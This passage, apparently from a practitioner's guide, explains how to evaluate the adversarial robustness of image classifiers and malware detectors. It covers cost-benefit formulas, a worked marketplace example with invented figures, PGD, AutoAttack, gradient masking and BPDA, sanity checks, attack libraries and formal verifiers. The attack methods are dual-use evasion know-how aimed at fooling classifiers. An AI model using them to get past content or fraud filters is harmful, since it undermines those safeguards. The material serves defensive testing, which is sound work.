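Their argument includes a simple calculation. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A and the robust one has accuracy A − z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on anything else. Both assumptions favour the robust model. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally expensive when

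$$\underbrace{c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p}_{\text{ordinary model}}=\underbrace{c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)}_{\text{robust model}} .$$

Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that would still be worth accepting:

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

Suppose a model has 95% accuracy and 1% of its inputs are attacks. If both kinds of error do equal harm, a robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and few robust models are that good. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points, and at 50 times it is about 32. The formula therefore supports Raff and colleagues' advice only where attacks are rare or do little harm. They recognise this, and give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the money may disappear abroad and cost the lender far more than an honest borrower's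 default.

They recommend several ways to make attacks rarer. A company can require a payment card or a verified identity before anyone may use the system, add rules that don't depend on the model, and retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate p.

Raff and colleagues then discuss eight cases, most of them from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. A more robust face model might have helped, but Raff and colleagues think that registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have worked better. This seems right, but the judgements in all eight cases are their own, and nobody has tested whether the measures they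 suggest would have stopped the attacks.

Raff and colleagues accept that design has limits. The antivirus company Cylance sold a detector that people could install at home, and outsiders took it apart and learned how to make malicious files pass. The researchers consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in this case. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. For other organizations, they expect the balance to shift over time, because as companies close the easier routes of attack, the model may become the easiest one left.

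Gmail is a hard case for Raff and colleagues' argument because anyone can send an email, Google can't ask every sender for a payment card, and one malicious attachment can do a lot of damage. Gmail's attackers could also download the model's weights, although Raff and colleagues call white-box attacks impractical for the average company. They make an exception for models that attackers can take apart, which covers this case, but a company that only looked up "white-box" in their table would have dismissed the risk.

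Google's remedy, however, relied more on system design than on making the model robust. Nasr and colleagues first tried adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked files. Accuracy on unattacked files fell from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and below 90% when they changed 15. At Gmail's scale even a small loss affects millions of people, so they abandoned this approach. Instead, Gmail now scrambles the model's input with a secret key, which makes the published version a poor guide to the one in use. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file. Against the new version, even an attacker with large resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The defence would fail if the key leaked, and an attacker who could send very large numbers of test files might still get around it.

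Raff and colleagues are probably right that a company should look for a design change before it pays for a robust model, even where the input is open and errors are costly. But the company still needs to test its model, because Google would not have known that it needed the change if nobody had attacked the model.

### Triage for the marketplace

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating how likely an attack is from what it would cost and earn the attacker, multiplying that likelihood by the damage, and comparing the result with the price of a defence. The analyst could do this for the marketplace in five steps. All the figures are invented.

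1. **Put a cost on each kind of error.** An ordinary mistake costs £4 in staff time and lost sales. A banned item that gets through because a seller disguised it costs £200 on average, or 50 times as much.
2. **Find out how banned items get through now.** Of the last 100 that staff removed, sellers had placed 60 in a category that the site doesn't scan and had cropped or obscured 30. The other ten are unexplained. The site should scan the missing category before anyone works on the classifier.
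3. **Write down what a seller can see and how often they can try.** Sellers see only the decision and can upload 50 photographs a day from each account. Accounts are free, so a realistic test should allow several hundred attempts. The engineers also built the classifier from a public model, so the test should let the attacker practise on that model.
4. **List the changes that still let the seller sell the item.** Cropping, blurring, stickers and a new photograph from another angle all qualify. So do small pixel changes, but they take more skill.
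5. **Estimate how common attacks are.** Staff check 5,000 random uploads and find 25 that sellers had altered to hide a banned item, or 0.5%.

Testing therefore starts with simple photographic changes, followed by a trial-and-error search with a few hundred attempts. Because the site retrains the classifier on sellers' uploads, somebody should also check a sample of the labels for poisoning. A white-box attack comes last, since few sellers could carry one out. It is still worth running because the engineers already have the weights, and the result shows what a better-informed attacker could do.

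The analyst can also work out whether to buy robustness. Suppose the company's existing classifier has an accuracy of 97%, and the robust replacement has the 90% clean accuracy and 64% accuracy under attack from the earlier example. Raff and colleagues' formula assumes that a robust model does as well under attack as it does normally, which this one doesn't. Writing R for accuracy under attack and keeping their assumption that the ordinary model misses every disguised item, the replacement pays for itself when

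$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} > \frac{z(1-p)}{pR}=\frac{0.07\times 0.995}{0.005\times 0.64}\approx 22 .$$

The actual ratio is 50, which favors the robust classifier if the 64% holds for the photographs sellers submit. That figure came from a test of small pixel changes, but the sellers in this example mostly crop. If the replacement caught only 20% of the cropped photographs, the ratio would have to exceed 70 to justify switching, and the company would do better to keep its current classifier. The engineers should measure R on cropped and obscured photographs before the company decides.

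## Running an attack test that can be trusted

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, because the test counts an image as robust whenever the attack finds no adversarial example, even if one exists. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested a handwritten-digit classifier whose published accuracy under attack was 64.25%, and their attacks reduced that accuracy to zero.

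### The standard search

Most white-box tests rely on projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, which is a number that rises as the model moves towards a wrong answer. The gradient of the loss shows how a small change to each input value would affect it. With an ℓ∞ budget, the search runs as follows:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
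3. Move each value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, or outside the valid brightness range, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from other random points and keep any adversarial example that turns up.

Write x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k moves, L for the loss and η for the step size. One pass through steps 2 to 4 is then

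$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\right),$$

where the sign function keeps only the direction of each change and P returns the image to the permitted region.

The two-unit network used earlier to explain certificates is small enough to attack by hand. After retraining, its margin near the input (1, 0) was 2x₁ − 1.5, and the attacker tries to push it below zero. With a budget of 0.3 and a step of 0.1, PGD lowers x₁ to 0.9, 0.8 and then 0.7. The margin falls from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.1 and then −0.1, so the network misclassifies the input. A fourth step would take x₁ to 0.6, which is outside the budget, so PGD would move it back to 0.7.

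### Smallest-change attacks and black-box search

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. The tester sets ε, and PGD searches for an error within that limit. A smallest-change attack searches for the nearest adversarial example to each image and returns its distance. If those distances are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255 for four images, two images survive at a budget of 8/255 and one at 10/255, so a single run gives the accuracy at every budget. Fixed-budget attacks suit a claim about one stated budget, such as the 64%, but an analyst who hasn't chosen a budget will learn more from a smallest-change attack.

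Both kinds normally use gradients, which the tester can't compute if a supplier runs the model and returns only its outputs. If those outputs include scores, the tester can estimate a gradient by nudging each input value up and down and comparing the scores. This takes 6,144 queries per step for a color image of 32 by 32 pixels. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing groups of pixels together, or by trying random changes and keeping the ones that help. If the supplier returns only a category, the search is even slower. Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries are not unusual.

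An attack that uses crops and rotations needs no gradient, because there are few enough of them that a program can try a fine grid of angles and positions for each photograph.

### Ways for the search to fail

The simplest mistake is to stop the attack too early. Two steps against the small network leave the margin at 0.1, so the test would count that input as robust. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, though attacks on some defences have needed a million. They see little point in saving computation by running fewer steps, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 but not 1,000. They also recommend trying at least ten random starting points, in case the search gets stuck near one of them.

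Adding steps to an attack doesn't always make it stronger. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss soon levels off, often well below what a better search would reach. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under a stronger set of attacks.

The tester can also choose a bad loss. Most testers use cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct category. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it turns a margin of 0.5 between the top two scores into 500. The model then gives the second category a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, so PGD stays where it started.

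Croce and Hein avoid this with a loss based on a ratio. For a correctly classified image whose three highest scores are z₁, z₂ and z₃, it is

$$L = -\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}.$$

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy under attack of 79.7% when the search used cross-entropy and 44.5% when it used the ratio.

### Gradient masking

The rescaled scores are an example of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients have become useless to the attack. Rounding has the same effect. If the small network first rounds its inputs to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to x₁ usually makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves (1, 0). The adversarial example at x₁ = 0.7 still exists, and an attacker could find it by guessing, because one in 12 of the points within the budget gives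 an error.

A tester can get around the rounding by leaving it out when computing the gradient and putting it back when checking the answer. PGD then takes the same three steps as before. This is a simple case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a component's unusable gradient with a usable estimate. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) traces BPDA to a 2018 study by Athalye and others, which also described defences that spoil gradients through randomness or by making them extremely small or large.

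Researchers sometimes mask gradients by accident and publish the results. Sabre, a defence that filters images before classifying them, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. The paper reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that the test code had applied BPDA to a filter whose real gradient was usable, which gave the attack a much worse gradient. Carlini changed one line to restore the real gradient, and Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to zero.

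Three revised versions of Sabre's code followed, and Carlini found a way around each. One contained a rounding function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Against the last version, he reduced accuracy to 4% by adding a minus sign, which reversed the direction of the search.

### Defences that use randomness

Some defences make a random choice every time they classify an image, for instance by adding noise. A single gradient reflects only one such choice, so an attack step based on it may not work against the next. Averaging n gradients reduces the random error by a factor of √n, or about 4.5 for the 20 gradients that Croce and Hein average. When they tested one randomised CIFAR-10 defence this way, its accuracy under attack was 26.3%, compared with a published figure of 52.8%.

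Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) point out in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that a model can be random by mistake. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random units during training. If an engineer forgets to take the model out of training mode before the test, dropout stays on and can interfere with the attack.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without one very limited in use, even if it includes the best published attacks. Researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences, and a new defence may stop them for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. The tester therefore has to work out what in the new defence could make the attack's search for adversarial inputs fail, and change the attack to get around it.

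Boytsov and colleagues put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it briefly. Accuracy was 91% on clean images and 88% under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. But the cleaning network hardly altered the images, so an attacker could leave it out when computing gradients. That one change to PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. The cleaning network had no rounding or other obvious obstacle to gradients, so a reviewer would probably not have suspected gradient masking from a description of the model.

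If the marketplace's classifier is a standard network with no unusual additions, the engineers mainly need to adapt the attack to the steps that prepare each photograph. They should include the site's resizing and compression in the attack, using an approximate gradient where necessary. If a vendor has added a special defence, the company needs a specialist who can study it and design an attack for it.

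### Checks that expose a bad test

Someone who can't design an attack can still check for results that don't make sense. Carlini and colleagues list many such checks, and these are the most useful here.

| Check | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy with and without an attack | No higher under attack | Leaving the image alone is an allowed change |
| Raise the budget | Accuracy falls or stays level | A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does |
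| Remove the limit on changes | Accuracy reaches zero | The attacker can swap the image for one of another category |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps do at least as well | A longer search can correct its course |
| Double the number of steps | Little difference | A large drop means that the search had not finished |
| Compare white-box and black-box attacks | White-box does at least as well | A white-box attacker has the same information and the gradients too |
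| Try thousands of random changes | Few errors that the gradient search missed | A guided search should beat guesswork |
| Fix a randomised model's choices | The attack succeeds | If it still fails, the randomness was not what stopped it |
| Attack a similar model that has no defence | The attack succeeds | If it fails here too, the attack is faulty |

Sabre's published results failed several of these checks. A speech classifier protected by Sabre had a reported accuracy of 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Another reported accuracy was 92.66% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is impossible, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image plain grey, and a classifier can then only guess. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and an image of the relevant part of the paper and told it where to look, and it identified both problems.

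Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is especially good at revealing gradient masking. Boytsov and colleagues ran a black-box version of PGD that estimates gradients from the model's scores. An adversarially trained model was 42% accurate under ordinary PGD and 53% accurate under the black-box version, which is the expected order. The order was reversed for the classifier with the cleaning network, which was 88% accurate under ordinary PGD and 5% accurate under the black-box version. The engineers should also make this comparison image by image, because two attacks with similar averages may succeed on different photographs.

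A test can pass every check and still be wrong. For example, if the step size is poor, doubling the number of steps may change nothing because the search is stuck. Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would probably satisfy their whole list, and that following it without thinking is likely to do harm. The checks also take time and judgement. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automated some of this work with six warning signs, which they tried on more than 15 models. This was an early step towards software that runs such checks unaided.

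### AutoAttack and its limits

Before 2020, researchers usually picked their own attacks and settings for each defence. Croce and Hein tried to remove those choices with AutoAttack. Its main component is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The step size starts at twice the budget so that the search can explore. At set points, the program halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

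AutoAttack runs this search once with cross-entropy and once with a form of the ratio loss that targets nine wrong categories in turn. It then adds FAB, a smallest-change attack, and Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The attacks' settings are fixed, but the user still has to choose the model, the images, the distance and the budget.

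The variety is useful because an attack that works on most models can fail completely on one. Against one CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB didn't lower accuracy at all, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with a published figure of 52.4%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random components. For 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts. AutoAttack became the standard test of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it that way.

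Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, to be used alongside adaptive attacks, but not everyone has used it that way. The Sabre paper says its defence withstood adaptive attacks, but according to Carlini, this meant that AutoAttack did no better than PGD. RobustBench allows for stronger attacks by listing each model's lowest known accuracy under any attack beside its AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes. That paper also replaces AutoAttack's fixed set of four attacks with combinations that a program selects.

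AutoAttack failed most strikingly on a defence tested by Boytsov and colleagues. It would have exposed the weakness of their single classifier, because Square Attack, which is part of standard AutoAttack, cut that classifier's accuracy to 1% on its own. They then built a system that picked one of three adversarially trained classifiers with cleaning networks at random for each query. They tested it with AutoAttack's procedure for randomised models and added Square Attack, which that procedure leaves out. Accuracy was still 90.8%, well above the 71.1% of the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time. An adaptive attack that ignored the cleaning networks reduced it to 18.2%.

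RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, so this one could not have topped the ranking. But a company can run AutoAttack on any model it likes, and the program only prints a warning if the model is random, which Boytsov and colleagues found easy to miss. In their experiments, AutoAttack failed when masked gradients and randomness occurred together. Randomness alone did not defeat it, as the attack worked well against random mixtures of three different networks without the cleaning component.

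### The same attack in different software

Even with a well-chosen attack, the result can depend on whose code the engineers run. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 gradient-based attacks, using code from six attack libraries and from the attacks' original authors. This gave 102 implementations, counting each distance measure separately. The study ran them on five CIFAR-10 models, with default settings where possible, and ran a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Each implementation could use up to 2,000 forward passes and gradient calculations combined per image. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its breakdown adds up to 650.

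To rank the attacks, Cinà and colleagues plot a model's accuracy against the budget. A stronger attack pushes the curve down faster and leaves a smaller area under it. They also draw a best curve, using the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image. If A is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, an attack's optimality is

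$$\frac{A\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area under the attack's curve}}{A\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area under the best curve}}.$$

Suppose A is 90% and ε₀ is ten brightness steps, so that Aε₀ is 900. If the area is 400 under the best curve and 500 under some attack's curve, that attack's optimality is (900 − 500)/(900 − 400), or 80%. The final score is the average over all the models. An attack that scored 100% would have found the smallest known change for every image, and none did. The score doesn't measure how far the best curve is from the true one, because all the attacks might have missed smaller changes.

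The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack was among the best ℓ∞ attacks, with 97.5% on CIFAR-10. But implementations of it differed widely:

| Test | Implementation | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 (the sum of all changes) | Original code | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 26% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Original code | 39.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib | 97% |

These gaps come from default settings. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox restarts the search five times, which used up the 2,000 passes before it could try smaller budgets. Without that cap, it might have done much better. On ImageNet, the original code used cross-entropy, whereas AdvLib used the ratio loss. Using the original code therefore doesn't guarantee a good test, since it did better in one comparison and worse in the other.

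Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. A crash is easier to notice than a poor default setting, which can inflate a model's measured accuracy without any warning. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it. Few security analysts could do that by reading the code, but they can ask the engineers to run the same attack from two libraries and explain any large difference in the results. AttackBench covers only image classifiers and attacks that use gradients, so its rankings are no guide to testing malware detectors or to black-box tests. Libraries also change between releases, so how well a library is maintained matters when choosing one.

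### Sampling error

The 64% in the marketplace's test comes from 1,000 photographs, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different figure. If the engineers drew the photographs at random, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times 0.36}{1000}}\approx 0.03,$$

or three percentage points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of images, from about nine points with 100 images to about one with 10,000. Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often test a sample. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. A difference of two points between two models tested on separate samples of that size could easily be chance.

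The margin covers only the random variation from choosing which images to test, so it would be just as narrow if the attack were useless. Boytsov and colleagues tested 500 images and reported 90.8% accuracy with a margin of 2.5 points. They call this a 99% interval, but the formula gives 2.5 points at 95% and about 3.3 at 99%. Both intervals are far above the 18.2% accuracy that remained under their adaptive attack, and testing more images would have narrowed them without correcting the estimate.

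For the marketplace, the 61% to 67% range therefore describes how the classifier would do on similar photographs against the same attacks. A better attack could push the figure well below 61%. For the 1,000 test photographs, only the certificates guarantee a minimum, which is 41%.

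## Choosing and maintaining evaluation software

The marketplace's engineers don't have to program an attack or a proof themselves. An attack library can produce a figure like the 64%, and a verifier one like the 41%. Researchers give away many such programs. The user still has to choose the threat model, set the program up correctly and decide whether the result is good enough.

### One test with an attack library

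The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free attack library written in Python. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, compared 11 libraries that deal with the security, privacy or fairness of models and found ART the most comprehensive for security. To test the marketplace's classifier with it, the engineers would go through four steps:

1. They put the classifier in a wrapper, a short piece of code through which ART can ask for scores and gradients. They also state the range of valid input values, so that the attack doesn't produce impossible colours.
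2. They pick an attack, such as PGD, and set the distance, the budget, the step size, and the number of steps and restarts.
3. They pass in the 1,000 test photographs with the correct labels, and ART returns an altered copy of each.
4. They run the classifier on the altered copies and count the correct answers. If it gets 640 right, its accuracy under attack is 64%.

Very little of this work is programming. Waheed and colleagues also wrote a library, AMULET, and in their example one line of code sets up PGD with a budget of 0.01, a second runs it and a third calculates the accuracy. The example doesn't set the number of steps or restarts, so the library uses its defaults. According to Waheed and colleagues, these give reasonable results for one family of networks on two image collections. Someone who tests a different model gets the same defaults unless they know to change them.

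The budget, ε, is also easy to get wrong because the library receives it as a number without a scale. An ε of 8/255 allows a change of eight brightness steps if the photographs use a scale from 0 to 1. If the site's code supplies them on a scale from 0 to 255, the same ε allows only about 1/32 of a step, and the attack will fail on nearly every photograph.

A similar mistake is harder to see. Many classifiers begin by standardising the image, subtracting an average from each value and dividing by a measure of spread. If the engineers wrap only the part of the model that comes after this step, and the spread is 0.25, a change of 8/255 there corresponds to only 2/255 in the photograph itself. The program would run normally but report too high a score. An analyst who doesn't understand the attack can still catch either mistake by asking the engineers to measure the largest difference between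 each original photograph and its altered copy. For most photographs, this should be close to eight brightness steps.

### ART and three alternatives

Foolbox, SecML-Torch and Counterfit do similar work. Foolbox accepts a list of perturbation budgets and returns a result for each, which helps if nobody has chosen one yet. Microsoft built Counterfit for security staff, who can list and run the available attacks by typing commands.

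In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) collected data on these and other tools from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They called a tool active if it had a commit (a saved change to the main version of the code) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026.

| Tool | Attacks | Contributors | Commits | First and last commit | Status, January 2026 |
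|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 74 | 109 | 13,057 | 2017, 2025 | Active |
| Foolbox | 55 | 32 | 1,711 | 2017, 2024 | Inactive |
| SecML-Torch | 5 | 10 | 503 | 2023, 2025 | Active |
| Counterfit | 82 | 7 | 64 | 2021, 2025 | Inactive |

Counterfit includes the most attacks, but it takes many of them from other libraries, including ART, so somebody has to update it when those libraries change. Its last commit was in 2025 but before 25 July, because a later one would have made it count as active. Although Counterfit was designed for people like the marketplace's analyst, it is therefore one of the riskier choices unless an engineer can confirm that it still works.

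ART looks like the safest choice of the four. IBM handed it to a foundation for open-source AI projects in 2020, so it doesn't depend on a single company's interest. But its users may wait a long time for help, since its developers took an average of 173 days to close a reported problem, compared with 42 for SecML-Torch. Development has also slowed, from 340 proposed code changes in 2021 to 108 in 2024.

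For an image classifier, the engineers could use ART for the main test and repeat one attack in SecML-Torch. AttackBench showed how much an attack's result can depend on whose code runs it. The status labels describe the projects as they were on a single day in January 2026, so the engineers should recheck each project's page before choosing.

### How long tools stay maintained

Owotogbe and colleagues started with 11 well-known tools, searched GitHub using 43 terms, and kept 17 of the 334 further projects they inspected, for a total of 28 tools. Five were active, 22 were inactive, and its owner had archived the other one, which makes the code read-only. The active tools were ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, LLMart and ASTRA-RL. SecML-Malware is for malware detectors, and LLMart and ASTRA-RL are for language models, so only ART and SecML-Torch suit the marketplace.

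A tool's popularity was a poor guide to whether it was still maintained. CleverHans, an early attack library, had 6,402 GitHub stars (roughly, bookmarks), more than any other tool, but nobody had committed a change to it since 2023.

The study estimates a median of 40.63 months from a tool's first commit until it becomes inactive. Elsewhere, the paper gives a median of 34.7 months. The difference is almost exactly 180 days, so the lower figure probably runs to the last commit and the higher one includes the following 180 days without commits. On the higher estimate, a tool has about a 92% chance of still being active after one year and a 30% chance after five. Estimates for longer periods are much less certain because few tools stayed active that long.

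If the marketplace adopts a new tool and expects to use the classifier for five years, it should plan for the tool's developers to stop maintaining it before then. Most of the tools came from universities, and Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that work on university projects often declines after the paper appears or the funding ends.

Evasion makes up 89.1% of the attacks the tools support, which leaves little for poisoning, backdoors or model theft. This suits the marketplace's classifier, since its main test is for evasion. But the site also retrains the classifier on sellers' uploads, and the engineers will find much less software for testing what a seller could do by poisoning that data.

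An inactive tool may still work well. AutoAttack, the standard test in the RobustBench ranking, is on the inactive list, and its last commit was in 2023. Its attacks have fixed settings so that researchers can compare results from different years, and frequent changes would make those comparisons harder. Owotogbe and colleagues make the same point in general terms and call a project abandoned only if it is archived or its maintainers have said so.

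An inactive tool can stop working when the software around it changes. For example, an attack library calls functions in a framework such as PyTorch, and can break if a new version of the framework renames one of them. Owotogbe and colleagues searched the tools' records for this kind of maintenance. Half of the closed requests that mentioned an API (the set of functions that one program offers to another) took less than five days, but some took so long that the average was 54 days. If a project is inactive, users may have to fix such problems themselves.

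The study covers only Python projects on GitHub, and its search was limited to the ten most popular projects and the first ten code matches for each search term. It also doesn't cover private use, so a tool that looks neglected may have a well-maintained copy inside some company. None of the 28 tools is a dedicated verifier, so the figures don't show how long verification software lasts.

### What a verifier needs and what it returns

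A verifier reads one file containing the network and another containing the property to prove. The network file is usually in ONNX, a format that the common frameworks can export. For one photograph, the property file gives a lower and an upper limit for every input value, followed by a condition on the network's output scores. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and therefore 6,144 limits, so engineers write a small program to generate the property file for each test photograph.

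Many verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB, which can confuse newcomers because the file describes the failure rather than the desired behavior. The failure is an input within the limits that makes a wrong category score at least as high as the right one. The good result is "unsat", which means that no such input exists. "Sat" means that the verifier has found one.

| Answer | Other names | What it means |
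|---|---|---|
| Proved | unsat, verified, certified | No allowed change can alter the answer |
| Refuted | sat, falsified | The verifier has found an adversarial example, which anyone can run to check |
| Undecided | unknown, timeout | The bounds were too loose or time ran out |

Given unlimited time, a complete verifier will always prove or refute the property. An incomplete one is faster, but when its bounds are too loose to prove the property, it can't determine whether an adversarial example exists. Papers don't always distinguish this undecided outcome from a refutation. For example, Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call an input "non-robust" when an incomplete verifier fails to certify it, although they explain that some of these inputs are robust. An analyst who took the label literally would count undecided photographs as vulnerable. It is safer to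 ask for separate totals of proved, refuted and undecided results, along with the time limit for each photograph.

Developers of verifiers compare their programs at VNN-COMP, a competition in which every program gets the same networks and properties and must answer within a time limit. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) credit the α,β-CROWN methods with state-of-the-art results there. A competition also helps to expose faulty proofs, because if one program reports a proof and another produces an adversarial example for the same property, the organisers can run the example to see which is right.

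A high ranking is a good reason to try a verifier first, but it doesn't show that the program can handle the marketplace's classifier. The network may be too large or contain an operation that the verifier doesn't support. The engineers can find out in an afternoon by exporting the network and running the verifier on ten photographs. If all ten come back undecided, a longer time limit might help, but more likely the company needs a network trained for certification.

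### Combining attacks and verifiers

Verification is slow, and much of the time goes on photographs that a faster method could have settled. An adversarial example from even a simple attack refutes the property, and a valid proof establishes it even if other verifiers failed. A program can therefore try the fast methods first and use the slow ones only on the photographs still unsettled.

Veriphi begins with a simple gradient attack, which by default runs for up to ten seconds per image. If the attack fails, the program calls a verifier from the α,β-CROWN family. Deshmukh and colleagues ran Veriphi on 512 MNIST images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The attack settled 40% of the images, and the average time per image fell from 1.21 seconds to 0.22. This is a reduction of 82%, although Deshmukh and colleagues report 85%.

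Skipping the verifier for 40% of the images would normally save about 40% of its running time. The reported saving would require the skipped images to take about 2.7 seconds each in the verifier, compared with 0.23 seconds for the others. This is possible, since a verifier can run for a long time on a false claim, but the paper doesn't report times for the two groups separately.

Another result in the same paper calls for more caution. For an MNIST network trained with interval bounds, the share of certified images rises from 18% at a perturbation budget of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. A proof for 0.08 also covers every smaller change, so the share certified at 0.01 should be at least as high. Chance differences between samples of 512 images would explain only a few points of the gap, so the test or the table must contain a mistake. An analyst could spot it without knowing how the verifier works.

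Maleki and Adibi run two verifiers in sequence. The first uses linear programming, which is quick but gives loose bounds. The second uses semidefinite programming, which needs more computation but gives tighter bounds. They tested both verifiers on two small MNIST networks with 500 hidden units each, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Only one of the networks was trained with a method designed for the quick verifier.

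| | Trained for the quick verifier | Trained another way |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the quick verifier | 82% | 42% |
| Certified by the slow verifier | 88% | 88% |
| Certified by the two in sequence | 88% | 88% |
| Time per image, slow verifier alone | 329 minutes | 329 minutes |
| Time per image, both in sequence | 59 minutes | 191 minutes |
| Attack succeeded | 12% | 10% |

The slow verifier certified the same share of images for both networks, whereas the quick verifier alone would have made the first look about twice as robust as the second. Together, the certificates and the attack settle every image for the first network and all but 2% for the second.

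The saving in time follows from simple arithmetic. If the quick verifier takes t₁ per image and certifies a share s, and the slow one takes t₂, the average time per image is

$$t = t_1 + (1-s)\,t_2 .$$

With s = 0.42 and t₂ = 329 minutes, the second term is 191 minutes, which equals the combined time in the paper if the quick verifier takes no time. The other combined times fit the formula equally well, so Maleki and Adibi seem to have calculated these times instead of measuring them. The true saving is smaller if the images left for the slow verifier are harder than average.

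They reduce the time further by splitting the slow verifier into stages, adding constraints only when the earlier ones aren't enough, and skipping constraints that barely affect the bounds. This brings the averages down to 35 and 111 minutes. At 111 minutes per image, the marketplace's 1,000 test photographs would still take one machine 77 days, and its classifier is presumably much larger than a network with 500 hidden units. The company could benefit more from applying the same idea to faster verifiers.

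In another test, the quick verifier certified 14% of the images and the slow one 22%, but running them in sequence certified 36%. That is the sum of the two shares, so the verifiers had no certified image in common, even though the slow one's tighter bounds should let it prove nearly everything the quick one can. Maleki and Adibi explain that the slow verifier's calculations often fail to finish properly. If so, a second verifier is useful as a backup as well as a way to save time.

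However, because a combination accepts a proof from any one verifier, a bug in any of them puts false certificates into the total. False certificates from the faulty certifier that Tobler and colleagues examined would have counted even when every sound verifier in the combination had found no proof. The engineers should therefore record which program certified each photograph, so that they can withdraw its certificates if somebody later finds a fault in that program.

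### Turning research code into components

Researchers propose new defences more often than they turn them into software that others can use. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) tried to get 35 published defences working together. The defences dealt with evasion, poisoning, privacy, model theft and several other problems.

Eleven of the 35 defences had no public code. The team set aside four more because their code was for tables of data, and Landseer handles images. Of the remaining 20, 14 worked, some after small repairs such as replacing outdated packages, and six had bugs that the team couldn't fix. The team integrated 11 defences into Landseer.

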